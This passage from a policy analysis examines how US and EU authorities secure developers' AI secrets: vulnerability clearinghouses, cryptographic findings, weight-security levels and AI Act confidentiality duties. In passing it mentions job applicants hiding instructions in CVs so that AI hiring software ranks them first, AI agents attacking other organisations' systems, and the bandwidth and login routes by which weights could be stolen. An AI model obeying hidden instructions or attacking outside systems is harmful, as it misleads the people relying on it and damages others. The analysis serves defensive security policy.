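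The clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 called for in June 2026 is a good test of these arguments because it is meant to pool vulnerability reports. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle and announced that it had already begun taking in vulnerabilities from across industries. The reports go to VINCE, a system run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research organisation. A contractor therefore holds the reports, while the Treasury leads the programme and CISA helps run it. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted at the launch that the administration had not specified which agency would oversee daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data.

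In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris called the pool "a juicy target for adversaries." Moussouris runs the firm Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on disclosing and handling vulnerabilities. Her reasoning matches the model. Without the clearinghouse, a thief would have to break into more than a thousand software projects and companies to get the same flaws, and would have effectively no chance of doing that in a year.

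The longer reports stay in the system, the more a thief could steal. If 100 arrive each week and staff and vendors fix each one within a week, the store holds about 100 unpatched flaws at any time. If each fix takes three months, it holds about 1,300. Moussouris doubts that the Carnegie Mellon team has enough analysts for a programme of this size, and without more money, reports could sit for weeks or months before anyone reads them. Fixing the flaws also takes time. According to Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Anthropic's own disclosure dashboard showed patches for only 97 of nearly 1,600 confirmed bugs, although the company had not updated it since 22 May and the real number may have been higher. Hiring analysts would therefore limit what a thief could steal, as encrypting the database would.

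Gold Eagle will probably receive only a small share of all flaws, because taking part is voluntary and most researchers will keep reporting to whoever makes the software. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, described the clearinghouse as the place to go when something "needs national coordination". If researchers use it that way, the flaws it holds will be much more valuable on average than the rest.

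There are good arguments for pooling anyway. Moussouris herself thinks a clearinghouse that checked reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would be valuable if the government ran it well. Officials know which industries foreign hackers are targeting and could tell developers which flaws to fix first. Attackers are already finding flaws without stealing anyone's list. The security firm Mandiant reported in March that patches came an average of seven days after working attacks. Faster patching matters more when attackers already know many of the flaws, and a stolen list then helps them less.

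Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, sees no need for the government to do this, since private companies are already coordinating fixes. The Linux Foundation, Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat had started their own schemes by August. If these schemes and Gold Eagle pass reports to one another, a single flaw could end up in four databases. If each had an independent 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 19%. Lorenc expects a flowchart for each vulnerability that sets out whom to tell and in what order, but the number of recipients matters as much for security as the order.

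The weakest holder may also be a government agency. Luta Security notes that keys to CISA's Amazon cloud accounts sat in a public code repository for six months. Nothing links that lapse to Gold Eagle's data, but CISA helps run the programme, and the lapse is a reason not to assume that its q is low.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

In 2026 developers gave the US government a few secrets that may be worth more than any single software bug. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that both companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. According to VandeHei, at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, had told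 the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected standards. They also have not disclosed whether the flaws weaken the mathematical assumptions or defeat them completely. The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*.

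Earlier findings stayed secret for a much shorter time. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that the company told the US government and industry partners before publishing. Once Anthropic published, nobody had any reason to steal the government's copy. The December findings have no publication date, so every holder has to guard them indefinitely.

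*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a post in which Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something". With Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, the NSA and CAISI, that makes at least seven organisations that know part of the secret. If all seven held full copies, and each had a 5% chance of leaking in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 30%. The real figure is probably well below that, because a briefing need not include the method, and perhaps only three or four of the seven hold enough to rebuild an attack. Even a briefing without the method could help a foreign mathematician by showing which standard to work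 on.

Whoever received both companies' reports could compare them and see whether two teams had found the same flaw by the same route. If they had, a third team elsewhere would probably find it soon. Knowing this would help the government decide how fast to move, but a thief who stole both reports could make the same comparison.

Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, reports VandeHei, who notes that the labs are responsible for their own security. Even if, as this suggests, the NSA protects secrets better than the labs do, reporting a weakness to the NSA leaves the lab's copy in place, so the report could only add to the risk of theft. In return, the government got time to act. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies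 say it does not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

The secret loses value as more systems switch, much as a software flaw does when users install the patch. It will lose value more slowly than a flaw, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, as the NSA's notice also warned. Anyone who steals the methods after the switch could still try them on messages recorded before it.

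## Federal security baselines compared with security levels for model weights

How well a government body can guard AI secrets depends partly on the rules it must follow. American agencies secure their computers under rules based on the harm a breach would do, while AI security specialists mostly use a scale, published by RAND in 2024, based on the skill of the attacker. Both can be used to assess whether an agency could safely hold a copy of a frontier model, but an assessment under one is hard to translate into the other.

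### How a US agency secures a system

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) makes each agency responsible for protecting its information, including on systems that contractors run for it. MITRE, a non-profit that operates research centres for the US government, notes that agencies generally follow NIST's Risk Management Framework. Under the framework, agencies choose security controls from a NIST catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. A control is a single safeguard, such as logging who opens a file.

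Suppose CAISI needs a server for its results on an unreleased model. Staff first rate the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The rating is low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm and high for severe or catastrophic harm. The highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system, so a server rated high for confidentiality and low for the other two is rated high overall. Staff then take the matching baseline, a preset selection of controls from the catalogue, and adjust it to local risks. Once the controls are in place, assessors check them, and a senior official decides whether to accept the remaining risk and let the system run. Monitoring continues for as long as the system is in use.

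Many of the controls contain blanks for the agency to fill in. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reprints NIST's wording for dozens of these controls. The control on staff screening, for example, requires an agency to screen people before giving them access and to rescreen them on a schedule it chooses. Two agencies with the same baseline can therefore protect the same file quite differently.

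The ratings are also poorly suited to other people's secrets. They are officially based on harm to the agency's own operations and assets and to individuals. NIST's guidance adds that agencies should consider harm to other organisations and the nation, but an agency could still easily underrate the harm to a developer that loses its lead over rivals.

NIST is writing supplements to the baselines, called overlays, for AI systems. In an outline from January, NIST (2026) assumed that organisations using its planned overlay for predictive AI would already have the moderate baseline in place, and asked readers whether that was right.

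### Classified systems and rooms

Under FISMA, classified systems follow separate rules from the Committee on National Security Systems. The committee's Instruction 1253 draws on the same NIST catalogue but keeps the three ratings separate and adds controls for classified information. The *SL5 Control Catalog* describes the layers of controls in Impact Level 6, the US military's standard for cloud services that handle secret data. The first layer is FedRAMP High, the federal programme's version of the high baseline for cloud providers. The next layers are Instruction 1253, then an overlay for classified information, then the military's own additions. Where two layers conflict, the later one takes precedence.

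Intelligence Community Directive 705 sets a separate standard for the sealed offices where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. As Thiergart and colleagues summarise it, the walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken, soundproof shell. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is in the open and within 15 if it is in an approved safe. Further rules, known as TEMPEST, cover the electromagnetic signals that computers give off, which a nearby spy could read.

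CAISI's mandate is for unclassified evaluations, but its agreements also support testing in classified environments, so the same model could fall under either set of rules, depending on where a test runs.

### RAND's scale and the work on SL5

RAND interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from password guessing to an armed break-in. The experts estimated how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. RAND then generally assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers could use the method it blocks. Anyone weaker than a leading state service probably couldn't use eight of the methods, so defences against those eight matter only at the top two levels.

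| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services, which can run more than 100 a year | 4 |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 8 |

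Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A layer counts as independent if it would still hold after every other layer had failed. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses, and RAND wrote that nobody could yet reach SL5.

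The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Its first standard is a March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, with contributors including OpenAI's security chief and a deputy security chief at Anthropic. The draft assumes an attack by about 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

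Britain has begun similar research. According to the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), AISI, its parent department at the time and the National Cyber Security Centre set up a joint programme to develop protections for weights. In January they asked industry which methods were mature, what they would cost and when they would be ready, which suggests that the government did not then have a finished design for guarding weights.

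### Why the two scales do not convert

A federal rating depends on how much harm a breach would do, while RAND's security level depends on which attackers a system can withstand. A benefits agency's payment system might rate high even if no foreign spy had any interest in it, because a month-long failure could do severe harm. A system could meet SL4 while holding nothing of value. RAND leaves open which level a given model needs, because that requires a separate judgement about how much its theft would matter.

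In practice, the harm a theft would cause and the capability of the likely attacker tend to rise together, since states put more effort into stealing dangerous things. An agency may also add controls to its baseline when its risk assessment identifies a state attacker. But the high baseline itself is the same whether the likely thief is an amateur or a foreign intelligence service, and an official could approve a system with little beyond that baseline.

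RAND's security levels refer to several federal standards. SL3 includes the rules for contractors that hold sensitive unclassified government information (Special Publication 800-171), SL4 includes FedRAMP High, and SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that of top secret intelligence. A high system does not necessarily meet SL4, because FedRAMP High is only one of about forty items in the SL4 benchmark. The others include hardware limits on outgoing data and a security team of about 100 people, and SL4 also requires everything in SL1 to SL3.

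Individual controls are much easier to match between the federal baselines and the security levels for model weights than whole levels are. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as an overlay on the NIST catalogue, so each entry gives NIST's text and then what SL5 adds. For instance, one NIST control allows only approved software to run and lets the agency decide what is on the list. The SL5 version requires testing and a cryptographic signature for all code that runs next to the weights, and bans interactive programming there. An agency that expected to hold weights could use these entries to strengthen its existing baseline, but the draft is too incomplete to be its whole plan.

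### One copy of the weights, row by row

The comparison is clearest for a single asset, a copy of a frontier model's weights on an agency's own machines. It covers only what the rules require. Auditors have plenty of evidence on whether agencies comply.

| Protection | RAND's benchmark | High baseline | Classified system |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with access | SL3: at most 100 through output-limited tools, 50 on an isolated network, 20 able to make copies | Short of SL3: access only for those who need it, but no maximum | Partly closes the gap: clearance and need to know, but no maximum |
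| Outbound data | SL3: limited output or an isolated network. SL4: hardware cap of about 5% of the weights a year. SL5: 50 GB a month | Short of SL3: monitored boundary, no cap on volume | Can reach SL3 through isolation; SL4 needs a cap on links to other classified sites |
| Hardware | SL4: chips that protect weights in use, even from physical attack. SL5: sealed devices not yet built | Short of SL4: tamper protection, but nothing specific to AI chips | Partly closes the gap: shielded, guarded rooms, but the same chips |
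| Vetting | SL3: extensive screening every six months. SL4: a programme like the one for nuclear weapons staff | Short of SL3: agency sets the interval | Closes most of the gap: government investigation and clearance |
| Suppliers | SL3: security to match the organisation's own. SL4: verified origin for all software | Near SL3, short of SL4: supplier reviews and counterfeit checks | Partly closes the gap: stricter approval of products |
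| Attack testing | SL3: elite, well-funded outside team with source code and staff logins. SL4: experience with foreign intelligence services | Short of SL3: independent penetration tests, with no set standard for the team | Can close the gap if military or intelligence testers do the work |

The missing cap on outbound data is probably the most serious gap. A thief doesn't need all of a model's weights, because a compressed copy or even a part of the model may still work well. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the full size, which is 100 GB for a model of one terabyte (1,000 GB). Over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second, 100 GB could leave in about 13 minutes. SL4's cap of 5% allows 50 GB a year, so the same theft would take two years. With a server that can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour, one of RAND's examples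 for SL3, it would take about 28 years.

The SL5 cap of 50 GB a month is stricter than it looks, because it counts every route out of a network with no outside connection, including disks and paper, and several people must approve each export. NIST's catalogue contains a control on preventing data theft, but it sets no volume limit and the high baseline leaves it out. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these caps. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would cripple legitimate work and fail anyway.

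They also disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be safe unless the number drops to the low tens, while others found this unnecessary or unrealistic. The high baseline sets no maximum number. It limits access to those who need it for their work, and a big testing programme can need a lot of people. The baseline also omits dual authorisation, the rule that two people must approve a sensitive action, although this control is in the NIST catalogue. The SL5 draft requires dual authorisation for operations on the weights and two people in the room at all times.

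Government has an advantage in vetting staff because a company can't run a government background investigation. Thiergart and colleagues propose a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the one for federal clearances, but they write that private vetting is inherently limited and that developers may need the state's help. An agency with cleared staff already has that help. Its advantage is smaller on an unclassified system, where the depth of screening under the baseline depends on the risk of each post.

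Hardware is a weak point for any organization protecting model weights. RAND's experts agreed most strongly on confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts data only inside a protected area. Thiergart and colleagues report that current AI chips still fall short. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor for part of their protection, and the chipmakers' threat models exclude physical attacks. A classified room compensates somewhat by restricting physical access to the machine, but not against a cleared insider who can already enter the room.

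RAND's benchmark never allows third parties access to the weights from SL4 upwards. A government tester is a third party, so a developer that followed the benchmark literally could not give it a copy, however secure the agency was. An exception for governments would be defensible, but someone would have to write it, with conditions at least as strict as the developer's own.

### What developers say they meet

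Holding government agencies to the ideal security level is harsh if AI developers also fall short of it. Developers publish little about where they stand on RAND's scale. In *Security*, an undated talk on FAR.AI's website, the speaker said that no lab states its level publicly and that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops. That would fail SL2, which allows weights only on servers. The policy paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) judged that no company met SL3 as of July 2025. Both sources give outside estimates that may be out of date.

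Anthropic uses its own scale, on which the relevant level is the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company put the standard into force in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. A company could meet ASL-3 without meeting RAND's SL3, because the two treat insiders differently. SL3 covers insider threats, including disgruntled employees. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company amended a footnote in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders and any insider under a state's control from ASL-3. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control.

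Many of the controls resemble RAND's. In October 2024 Anthropic listed those it planned for ASL-3, some of which it already had. The list includes approval by several people and a hardware key for access to weights, time-limited access, research tools that work without direct access to the weights, decoy weight files that set off an alarm, and outside teams that simulate attacks by insiders and through suppliers. The high baseline requires few of these by name, and an agency that received a copy of Claude would have to build or borrow the tools.

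Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that it now requires protection against insiders. It also recommends, but does not promise, that the whole industry adopt SL4, with protection against insiders as senior as the chief executive. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since otherwise it would fall behind.

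The most recent public account is the October update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026). Anthropic protects its strongest models at ASL-3, which it describes as strong against most attempts to steal weights, though it declines to guarantee any particular level of protection against future attackers. It has built prototypes of isolated networks to learn how much they slow people down, and plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May the company doubted such networks were feasible within one or two years. The prototypes did not include matching physical security, but Anthropic has since added goals for the physical security of its data centres, as part of a wider effort due by July 2027.

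The government's position looks better against this practice than against SL5. A copy of the weights in a classified facility with cleared staff would probably be safer from burglars, bribery and remote hackers than a copy in a commercial data centre, provided the agency added the weight-specific tools. A copy on an unclassified system with only the high baseline would probably be less safe than Anthropic's own, because the baseline would not require the agency to limit copying or bandwidth. The first judgement is less certain because it assumes that the classified network is run well and that few people can reach the file.

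### What the EU asks of developers

The European Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code's chapter on safety and security as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. Signing is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. But since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules by demanding information, access to models or a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

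The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models. Like RAND, it bases security on the attackers to be stopped, and each developer must set a security goal that names them. They must include at least insiders and non-state outsiders, which is close to the range of SL3, although the Code doesn't use RAND's numbers. A developer that expects state attackers must include them too. The measures cover encryption of stored weights, a register of every place they are kept, limits on which people and software can access them, background checks and independent security reviews.

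The duty ends once the weights are public, and it does not apply to a model weaker than one anybody can already download. The chapter also expects developers to meet or exceed the state of the art in many cases, so the standard should rise as practice improves. These requirements bind developers, so the rules for a Commission official storing a copy of the same weights would have to come from elsewhere.

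### Whether a tester with only a login needs any of this

Most outside testers never hold the weights. If a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer has to cap the bandwidth and guard the building, and for most rows in the comparison ordinary office security is enough for the tester. An institute that only sends prompts has no weights to encrypt and no need for a shielded room, so requiring it to meet SL4 would waste money that could go to testing.

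But RAND's benchmarks also cover access to a model, including through a tester's account. SL3 rules out any separate interface that escapes the usual monitoring and limits, at least for sufficiently capable models. A service that lets testers use the model without filters can easily become such an interface. The developer could keep monitoring it, but an agency that runs classified tests may not want the company to read its questions. If the two sides agree to turn monitoring off, a thief using the tester's login would also go unmonitored.

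Limits on volume cause a similar problem. SL3 restricts how much one login can ask of a model, and RAND mentions 100 tokens (word fragments) a second as a rate at which an attempt to reconstruct the weights from the model's answers would probably still take months. If an institute ran 1,000 long tasks of a million tokens each, the test would take about 116 days at that rate, far more than the 30 days of early access that the American order provides. The developer would have to raise the limit, and anyone who stole the login could then use the higher limit too.

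A remote tester also holds test results and perhaps the developer's internal documents. For these, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) is a better guide than the scale for weights. It covers the methods and know-how behind a model, identifies 44 routes of attack on them, and proposes five further security levels. Bandwidth caps do little to protect this knowledge, because a thief can learn some insights from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. An AL3 tester who reads full internal reports may therefore need well-vetted colleagues and a private office more than a hardened data centre.

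The objection therefore applies only to the weights. A remote tester can leave protection of the weights to the developer, but it needs to defend its own logins, results and documents against the same states and criminals. The high baseline is a more reasonable starting point for these, since it covers accounts, logs and staff screening in detail. Hardware keys, short-lived logins and regular test attacks by a skilled outside team would give some protection against the stronger attackers.

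Remote testing may also become harder as developers improve their security. The SL5 draft puts the whole network on which a developer builds and uses its most sensitive models behind an air gap, with no outside connection. Remote offices can join over encrypted links, but only if they meet every SL5 requirement themselves. To test such a model, a government institute would have to send staff to the developer's facility, where anyone without the highest internal clearance needs a constant escort, or bring one of its own offices up to SL5. RAND's version is less strict because it would allow a model to answer questions from inside a sealed device, but RAND knew of no such device when it wrote.

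## Confidentiality duties under the EU AI Act

Officials who receive developers' files must follow Article 78 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a short article on confidentiality. The Code of Practice does not cover these officials. The Act can force developers to hand over documents, so developers depend heavily on how well Article 78 protects those documents.

### Who can demand what

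The Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and a system is a product that a company builds on a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The Commission alone supervises providers of general-purpose models, through its AI Office.

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for the technical documentation the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to check compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if those documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Office can request access through an interface or "other technical means", including source code, the human-written program that trains and runs a model. Article 92 does not mention weights. "Other technical means" may be broad enough for the Office to request a copy of the weights, but it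 would have to explain why testing through an interface was not enough.

A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

National market surveillance authorities check AI systems, mainly those the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring software. Article 74 gives them full access to a high-risk system's documentation and the data sets used to develop it. They can see source code only after a reasoned request, if they need it to check that the system meets the Act's requirements and other checks have not settled the matter. The law firm CMS still considers the power to see source code excessive in most cases, partly because most authorities would struggle to interpret the code (CMS's *There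 are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*).

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with a package known as the digital omnibus. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) put the AI Office in sole charge of most systems from the same company or group as the underlying model, including the big developers' own chatbots. The Office can seek information about these systems through a simple request, which a company may ignore but may not answer falsely, or through a binding decision. Its inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, examine records on any medium and take copies, which the Office then holds.

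### Article 78 clause by clause

Article 78 has applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine any model developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* reproduces the provision's five paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 binds the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies (the organisations that certify some products) and any other person or company involved in applying the Act. They must respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, to protect trade secrets and intellectual property, including source code. The duty also protects the Act's inspections and audits, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information. A report on how testers got round a model's safeguards would probably count as both a trade secret and a security matter. Trade secret protection has an exception, taken from the EU's trade secrets directive, for some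 disclosures by journalists and by whistleblowers who expose wrongdoing.

Paragraph 2, which deals with security, allows authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers. A developer can cite this limit when an official asks for a whole folder instead of one report.

Article 78 also requires authorities to put in place "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures", but does not define them. It does not require authorities to name the attackers they mean to stop, as the Code of Practice requires of developers, or list specific controls, as NIST's baselines do. It also doesn't require anyone to inspect an authority's systems before the files arrive. Two authorities could therefore protect the same document very differently and each believe it complies.

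Finally, authorities must delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The article sets no fixed deadline. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can impose a fine up to five years after an infringement, so it has reason to keep its files for years. At the hypothetical 5% annual risk used earlier, a file kept for five years has about a 23% chance of leaking, compared with 0.4% for one deleted after 30 days.

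The wording leaves a gap for outside experts. Paragraph 1 requires any person involved to keep information confidential, while paragraph 2 requires "the authorities" to secure and delete it. On a literal reading, a professor hired by the AI Office must keep a developer's report confidential but has no duty under paragraph 2 to secure the laptop that holds it. The Office would have to add that duty to the contract.

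Under paragraph 3, anyone who wants to disclose certain information that authorities have exchanged in confidence must first consult the national authority it came from. The sentence is hard to parse, but its conditions seem to limit this duty to cases involving police, border and asylum uses of AI. It does not require the authority's consent or any consultation with the developer.

The same paragraph gives stronger protection to police, immigration and asylum authorities that build their own high-risk systems. Their technical documentation stays on their premises. Market surveillance authorities can read it there or obtain a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may see it. The Act does not offer these terms to frontier developers, who would probably welcome them for their most sensitive reports.

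Under paragraph 4, the confidentiality rules do not prevent authorities from exchanging information or warning the public, and they do not override duties to give evidence under criminal law. Paragraph 5 lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. It is unclear whether this covers Britain's AISI, which is not a regulator.

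Some lawyers worry instead that Article 78 protects companies too well. An analysis on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the article favours secrecy, and proposes terms that would give regulators access in confidence. But it attributes to Article 78 a rule that confidentiality must not hinder enforcement, and the article does not contain those words. The nearest provision, in paragraph 1, lists effective implementation among the interests that confidentiality should protect. The two worries are compatible, since a company's secrets could stay hidden from the public and still be easy for a hacker to steal.

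Article 70 also requires national authorities to have adequate money, staff and infrastructure, including permanent staff who understand cybersecurity, and to take measures to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity". Every two years, governments report to the Commission on whether their authorities have enough money and people. Like Article 78, Article 70 does not define "adequate".

The Commission must follow a more detailed law, Regulation 2023/2841 on cybersecurity in EU institutions, which took effect in January 2024. It requires each institution to assess its risks, adopt security measures and a plan, and report significant incidents within 24 hours to CERT-EU, the institutions' emergency response team. An Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board monitors compliance and can issue warnings and recommend audits, but it cannot impose fines. The deadlines were September 2025 for the measures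 and January 2026 for the plan.

### One file and its four holders

Suppose a frontier developer's staff write a report on how they got past their own model's safeguards. The AI Office demands the report under Article 91 and stores a copy on the Commission's servers. The Office wants a second opinion, so it appoints an independent expert under Article 92 and sends another copy to the expert's university.

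Some months later, Germany's Bundesnetzagentur investigates hiring software that another company has built on the same model. Applicants have been hiding instructions in their CVs that make the software rank them first. That company knows little about the model's weaknesses, so the Bundesnetzagentur asks the AI Office for information. A part of Article 75 that the omnibus did not change gives the Office 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant, and the Office sends the report. A German equality body investigating the same software for discrimination requests the Bundesnetzagentur's documents under Article 77 and receives the report too.

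| Holder | Duty | Who enforces it | Developer's remedy after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Article 78 and Regulation 2023/2841 | The Commission itself; the Cybersecurity Board, which can warn but not fine | Damages claim against the EU in its General Court |
| Outside expert | Confidentiality under Article 78; security only as the contract requires | The Commission, as the client | Claim in a national court, for example over trade secrets |
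| Bundesnetzagentur | Articles 70 and 78, plus national cybersecurity law | German supervisors; the Commission can take Germany to court | Damages claim against the state in German courts |
| Equality body | Article 78 and national law | German supervisors | Damages claim against the state in German courts |

The developer may not find out about a leak at any of these steps, because Article 78 does not require anyone to tell a company that its file has been stolen. Data protection law sometimes requires notice when personal data leaks, but a report on safeguards may contain hardly any personal data. A developer that does not know about the leak cannot sue or fix the weaknesses in the report.

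The Act sets no fine for an authority that loses the report, though a developer that withholds it can face a large one. As amended, Article 99 covers infringements "by operators", meaning companies and others that build, sell or use AI systems, and a separate article sets the fines for model developers.

### Suing over a leak

Under Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU must compensate people for damage that its institutions cause. The claimant has to show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it, actual damage, and a direct link between the two. All three are hard to prove after a hack. Article 78 requires only adequate security, and a break-in by a leading foreign intelligence service does not prove that security was inadequate. The developer would also have to put a monetary value on its lost secret and show that the thief took it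 from the AI Office. In the example, it could have been stolen from any of the four holders or from the developer's own servers.

The EU's courts have awarded damages for mishandled information. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half the losses of Stanley Adams, who had informed on the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. The company had identified him from documents that the Commission gave it. That precedent may become relevant to the AI Office, which now runs a tool for developers' staff to report violations.

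In *Kočner v Europol* (2024), a suspect's private messages had leaked after both Slovak investigators and Europol, the EU's police agency, handled data from his phones. The Court held that he did not have to prove which of them was responsible, and awarded him €2,000. But it relied on a joint liability clause in Europol's founding law. The AI Act has no such clause, so a developer would probably have to prove which body leaked its information.

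A claim against the expert would rest on national law. The trade secrets directive gives companies a claim against people who steal a secret or disclose one in breach of a duty. It is less clear whether the directive covers someone who merely had a badly protected laptop. A developer therefore has its best chance to protect its report before handing it over. It can offer to let officials read the report on the developer's own systems, or provide a shorter version. If the AI Office demands information about a chatbot by binding decision, the developer can ask the Court of Justice to review that decision.

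### Enforcement in late 2026

A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office may need the panel's help, because the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Hiring outside experts would make up for the small staff, but it could also put files on more computers.

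The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers over general-purpose models took effect. The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include cybersecurity. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, on the purpose of the requests. The Commission wants to know how developers stop humans or AI from stealing their models, and how they protect the buildings and machines that house them. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators.

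Virkkunen did not name the companies, and the Commission has not published their answers. If they answered fully, the AI Office now holds several developers' descriptions of their own defences.

Pressure on developers to cooperate is growing. After AI agents attacked other organisations' systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents.

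National enforcement is much less advanced. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to choose their authorities and name a single point of contact. By March 2026, the Commission had listed contacts for eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marks the national decision as not yet final for three of the eight. By 17 June, according to the Future of Life Institute, nine countries had designated both required authorities, twelve had partly completed the process, and six, including Austria and Belgium, had designated none. Germany was in the middle group because its parliament had not yet passed the law that would appoint the Bundesnetzagentur.

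The omnibus delayed the requirements for high-risk AI systems in areas such as hiring until 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. Until then, national authorities have no such requirements to check a system against, so they have little basis for demanding its source code. As a result, frontier developers are sending their files to Brussels well before most national authorities are ready to ask for them. The omnibus did not change the confidentiality duties in Article 78.

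### Whether many authorities mean many weak points

CMS estimates that about 2,000 market surveillance authorities and 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights will interpret and enforce the Act. Its examples of market surveillance authorities include Greece's recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. The formula given earlier for many holders implies that a leak would be almost certain if each held a copy of a developer's file.

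The estimate is best read as an upper limit, because it seems to rest on lists of existing product-safety regulators. CMS also writes that every country had notified its authorities, which conflicts with the Commission's list and the Future of Life Institute's count. It points out that each authority acts only within its field, so a recycling agency, for example, has no role in overseeing a frontier model's safeguards.

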